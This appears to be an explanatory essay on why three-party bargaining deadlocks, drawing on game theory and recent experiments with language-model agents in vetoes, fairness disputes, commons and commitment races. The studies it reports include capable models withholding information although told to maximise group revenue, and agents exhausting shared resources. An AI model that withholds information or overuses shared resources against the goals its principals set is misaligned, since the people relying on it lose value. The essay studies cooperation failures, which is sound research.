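If A attacks B, the policy will be 0 or 0.5 with equal chances, which is 0.25 away from A's ideal on average. Fighting adds a loss of 0.125, for a total of 0.375, so A won't accept any policy above 0.375. If C attacks A, it expects the policy to be 0.5 away from its ideal and loses another 0.1 by fighting, for a total of 0.6. C therefore won't accept any policy below 0.4, so no policy is acceptable to both.

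Two states avoid this because both compare a deal with the same costly war. A third state gives each of them another target, so A can consider war with B while C considers war with A.

A third state can also keep the peace. In this example, C would join a war between A and B, and A would lose 0.625 in total from the three-way war. A will therefore accept any policy up to 0.625, so anything from 0.4 to 0.625 now satisfies everyone. But the threat of C joining isn't always enough. If B wants 0.1 and is three times as strong as each of the others, and A's loss from the fighting itself is 0.1, A will accept at most 0.36 even though C would join, while C still insists on at least 0.4.

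Gallop tried 6,888,000 combinations of strengths, preferences and costs, and 75,051 of them (1.1%) led to war. The combinations aren't a sample of real disputes, so the low rate doesn't mean the problem is rare in practice. In the historical data he cites, about 2% of disputes between two states became wars, compared with about 10% of disputes among three, though this may be because serious disputes draw in more states.

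Better contracts wouldn't solve this problem, because the states in the model already keep their promises. Making fights more expensive would.

### When agents disagree about what is fair

Agents can also deadlock when neither is greedy. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two players who must choose the same plan. One plan gives one player 4 and the other player 1, the second plan gives each player 2, and both get nothing if their choices differ.

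| Idea of fairness | What it recommends | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | The 4–1 plan | 5 against 4 |
| Best result for the worse-off player | The 2–2 plan | 2 against 1 |
| Highest product of the two payoffs | A coin toss between the plans | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, against 4 for either plan |

All three ideas are reasonable. But if one company trains its agent to seek the highest total and another trains its agent to help the worse-off player, the agents choose different plans every time and get nothing.

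If the plans paid 3–2 and 2–3 instead, every impartial idea of fairness would recommend tossing a coin. These ideas conflict when the players' positions are unequal, a problem that Diplomacy's equal draws avoid. Players who argue about sum-of-squares scoring have a similar dispute about fairness, but they have to settle it before the game starts.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the pairs typically cooperated. In bargaining games where the players had unequal positions, agents did slightly worse with separately trained partners that shared their idea of fairness, and much worse with those that didn't. In one game, some agents mistook a partner's attempt to be fair for cheating and punished it.

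The researchers propose giving an agent several acceptable ideas of fairness and letting it switch when its partner seems to be following a different one. Coordination then broke down only when the two agents shared no idea of fairness. But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If player 2 will accept either plan and player 1 insists on the one with the highest total, player 2 always gets 1 instead of 2. Each company therefore has a reason to send a stubborn agent, but two stubborn agents get nothing. These experiments had only two players, and a third would bring another idea of fairness to reconcile.

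Agents trained differently can fail to coordinate even when they want the same thing. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The two failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers deliberately trained the models differently, so the result doesn't show how often real systems would clash.

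### Three language models and a veto

A recent experiment closely matches the choice among a compromise, an excluding deal and a standoff. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one model play three representatives, each trying to get the most points for its own group. One of them requested a plan, another made the only offer, and then all three voted. If the offer failed, every group received a fallback payment. One game had these payoffs:

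| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise that the second party requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| Excluding deal that the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |

The requesting party voted no because 33 is less than 42. This game required unanimity, so everyone got the fallback, which was worth 44 fewer points in total than the compromise.

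Ali used GPT-4.1 to compare voting rules in 12 games with conflicting interests, playing each game twice under each rule. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 votes approved a new plan, and each of those plans left one party worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two votes approved a new plan. Both plans helped everyone, and the other 22 votes ended in the fallback. The majority results roughly match theory. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) shows that when three parties divide a dollar by majority vote, the proposer should get at least half and somebody should get nothing.

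Ali then ran 60 unanimity games with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B. The party that stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan always asked for a compromise, but the proposer offered one in only 6 games. When Ali also showed the proposer how many parties each plan would benefit, it offered one in 31 games. In both setups, the voters approved every compromise (37 in total) and vetoed every harmful offer (83 in total).

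The proposer caused most of these deadlocks by offering plans that somebody was sure to veto. It would have done better choosing at random, since half the plans were compromises. Granting the other party's request would have worked every time. This looks more like poor reasoning than hard bargaining, so more capable models might avoid it. The games also allowed only one offer, whereas real negotiators could try again after a veto.

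When two agents bargain, they nearly always reach a deal. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), 12 of 13 language-model agents agreed in at least 93% of the cases where a deal was possible. They differed more in how much value they secured. Among the agents that agreed most reliably, value scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.69, and the one that agreed most often had the lowest score. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports that only 21.2% of Claude's deals between buyers and sellers, and 14.5% of GPT-5.4's, left no possible gains unclaimed. About 8% of each model's deals did so and were also fair.

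AI agents can also be slow to finish bargaining. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulates bargaining in supply chains, agents took an average of 2.98 rounds when theory predicted 1.25. The extra rounds matter little if software can exchange offers in seconds, but they could be a problem if each one needs a manager's approval.

### Taking from a common pool

When agents share a resource by each taking what they want, without any deal, the usual failure is overuse. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes five agents that request computing power from one server with a fixed budget. Their combined requests may exceed that budget, which worsens service for everyone, even though some division would have worked.

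Hammond and colleagues cite a test of 15 language models on shared fishing grounds, pastures and pollution limits. Groups of agents running the best model avoided collapse only 54% of the time. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), five newer models always preserved a shared resource when all the agents had equal power, but three of the five always exhausted it when one agent became a "king". The two tests used different games, so they don't measure progress exactly, but the second suggests that models find it harder to preserve a shared resource when power is very unequal.

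AI agents can fail to cooperate even when they have nothing to lose by helping. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, told agents to maximise the group's revenue in a game where they could share information without penalty. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it.

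None of the experiments with three or more AI agents resembles a Diplomacy endgame closely enough to provide a rate of deadlock. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) comes closer than most because it involves several parties that negotiate over repeated rounds and can see how the others have voted.

### Would similar agents find it easier to agree?

AI systems trained on much the same text may find the same outcomes obvious, which would give them focal points. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, two players silently claim items on a table and lose points when they claim the same ones. The larger of two related models avoided these clashes better than the smaller one, but giving the models more time to reason didn't help.

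*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) shows how much models can differ in a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which players pay into a common fund and risk a catastrophe if they don't raise enough. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid exactly an equal share 99.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 72%, Claude Haiku 4.5 17%, Qwen3-235B 4% and Grok 4.20 2%. An equal split was therefore a strong focal point for Gemini but hardly one at all for Qwen and Grok.

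A focal point helps only if it leads to an outcome worth reaching. Gemini earned almost all of the best possible payoff when the chance of catastrophe was at least 50%. It still contributed its equal share when there was no chance of catastrophe, and earned only half of the best possible payoff. Grok fell 80% short of the best possible payoff on average across all levels of risk.

Copies of one model might have a stronger reason to cooperate. If A, B and C are identical, A should expect the others to make the same choice it does. It should then expect everyone to get 10 if it holds out for 45, and 30 if it accepts 30. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality, and Hammond and colleagues note that some decision theorists defend it.

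Actual copies don't reliably behave this way. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve that refilled over time. The copies couldn't communicate, and each tried to keep its own electricity running. They preserved the reserve when it could refill fast enough to meet their demand. When demand was 20% higher than the reserve could sustain, they drew it below the level at which it refilled fastest within seven rounds.

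Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI all made this mistake and had less power later. The researchers calculated that patient agents who cared only about themselves would have kept the reserve going. These copies acted as if they cared much less about the future, so being identical didn't help.

One model also played every role in Ali's experiment, yet the proposer usually offered a plan that another copy of the model vetoed. Copies in different positions have different information and interests. If A's company owned most of the cluster, the copy speaking for A might argue for a larger share while the copies speaking for B and C argued for equal shares. Similar agents could also work together against an outsider, which would make a deal that excludes the outsider more likely.

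### Readable code and enforceable contracts

Diplomacy players can't prove that they will keep a promise, but a program might be able to show its code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz described how this could work and called the result a program equilibrium. In Rosen's one-turn game, A and B could each submit a program that keeps the alliance if the partner's program is identical and otherwise attacks both rivals. If B submits anything else, A's program attacks, so B can no longer get 3 points by betraying a loyal ally. Matching programs give A and B 2 points each, while a program that always attacks gives B 0.

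This makes cooperation possible but doesn't settle whom to cooperate with. A and C could submit the same kind of program, as could B and C. The condition might also fail if two companies write programs that do the same thing with different code. With large neural networks, reading their billions of numbers doesn't reliably reveal what they will do. Hammond and colleagues write that many results on this kind of transparency are still theoretical.

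Enforceable contracts would remove the need to read anyone's code. B could put down a deposit that it would lose if it attacked A. In Rosen's game, betrayal gains B 1 point, so a deposit worth more than that would be enough to deter it. A contract could also make the failed deal in Ali's example work. If it bound the proposer to hand over 26 of its 77 points, the payoffs would become 51, 59 and 71, and every party would do at least as well as under the compromise.

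But contracts also help agents exclude each other. If A and B can sign a reliable deal for 45 each, B no longer has to fear being attacked next, and that fear protects the third player in Diplomacy. C can still make B a better offer, so majority rule with binding contracts may replace deadlock with exclusion or with endless counteroffers. Requiring unanimity protects C but lets any agent cause a standoff.

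Owners could also make deadlocks less costly. Suppose the three companies agree to rent the cluster to an outsider during a standoff, so that each earns 15 a day instead of 10. If their agents know this, holding out becomes worthwhile at a 50% chance of success instead of 57%. The owners can avoid this by instructing their agents to bargain as though a standoff still paid 10. The agents then behave as before, and each company earns an extra 5 a day during a deadlock.

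Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call this kind of arrangement a safe Pareto improvement, because it makes nobody worse off, however the agents would have bargained. But each owner has to trust the others to give their agents the same instruction.

### Committing too early

Commitments can also cause the deadlocks they are supposed to prevent. Suppose that before talks begin, each agent can commit to rejecting anything below 45, without seeing what the others do. If only one agent commits, the other two share the remaining 45 and get 22.5 each. If two commit, nothing is left for the third, which vetoes the deal, and all three get 10. The same happens if all three commit.

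All three agents staying uncommitted is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could get 45 instead of 30 by committing alone. In three of the equilibria, one agent commits and the others give way, but nothing determines which agent commits. If all three follow the same strategy, in the best equilibrium each commits with probability 37.5%. At least two then commit 32% of the time, and the average payoff falls from 30 to 23.7. In the worst such equilibrium, all three always commit and so deadlock every time.

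Letting agents see each other's commitments wouldn't necessarily help. The first to commit would get 45, so each would have a reason to rush, perhaps before it knew what the others needed. Hammond and colleagues therefore ask which commitments people should allow AI agents to make. A device that lets an agent threaten others can also let it resist threats.

Diplomacy players don't have this problem, because no threat or promise binds them when they write their next orders. This makes their alliances unreliable, but it also lets a player who has demanded too much back down and accept a draw.
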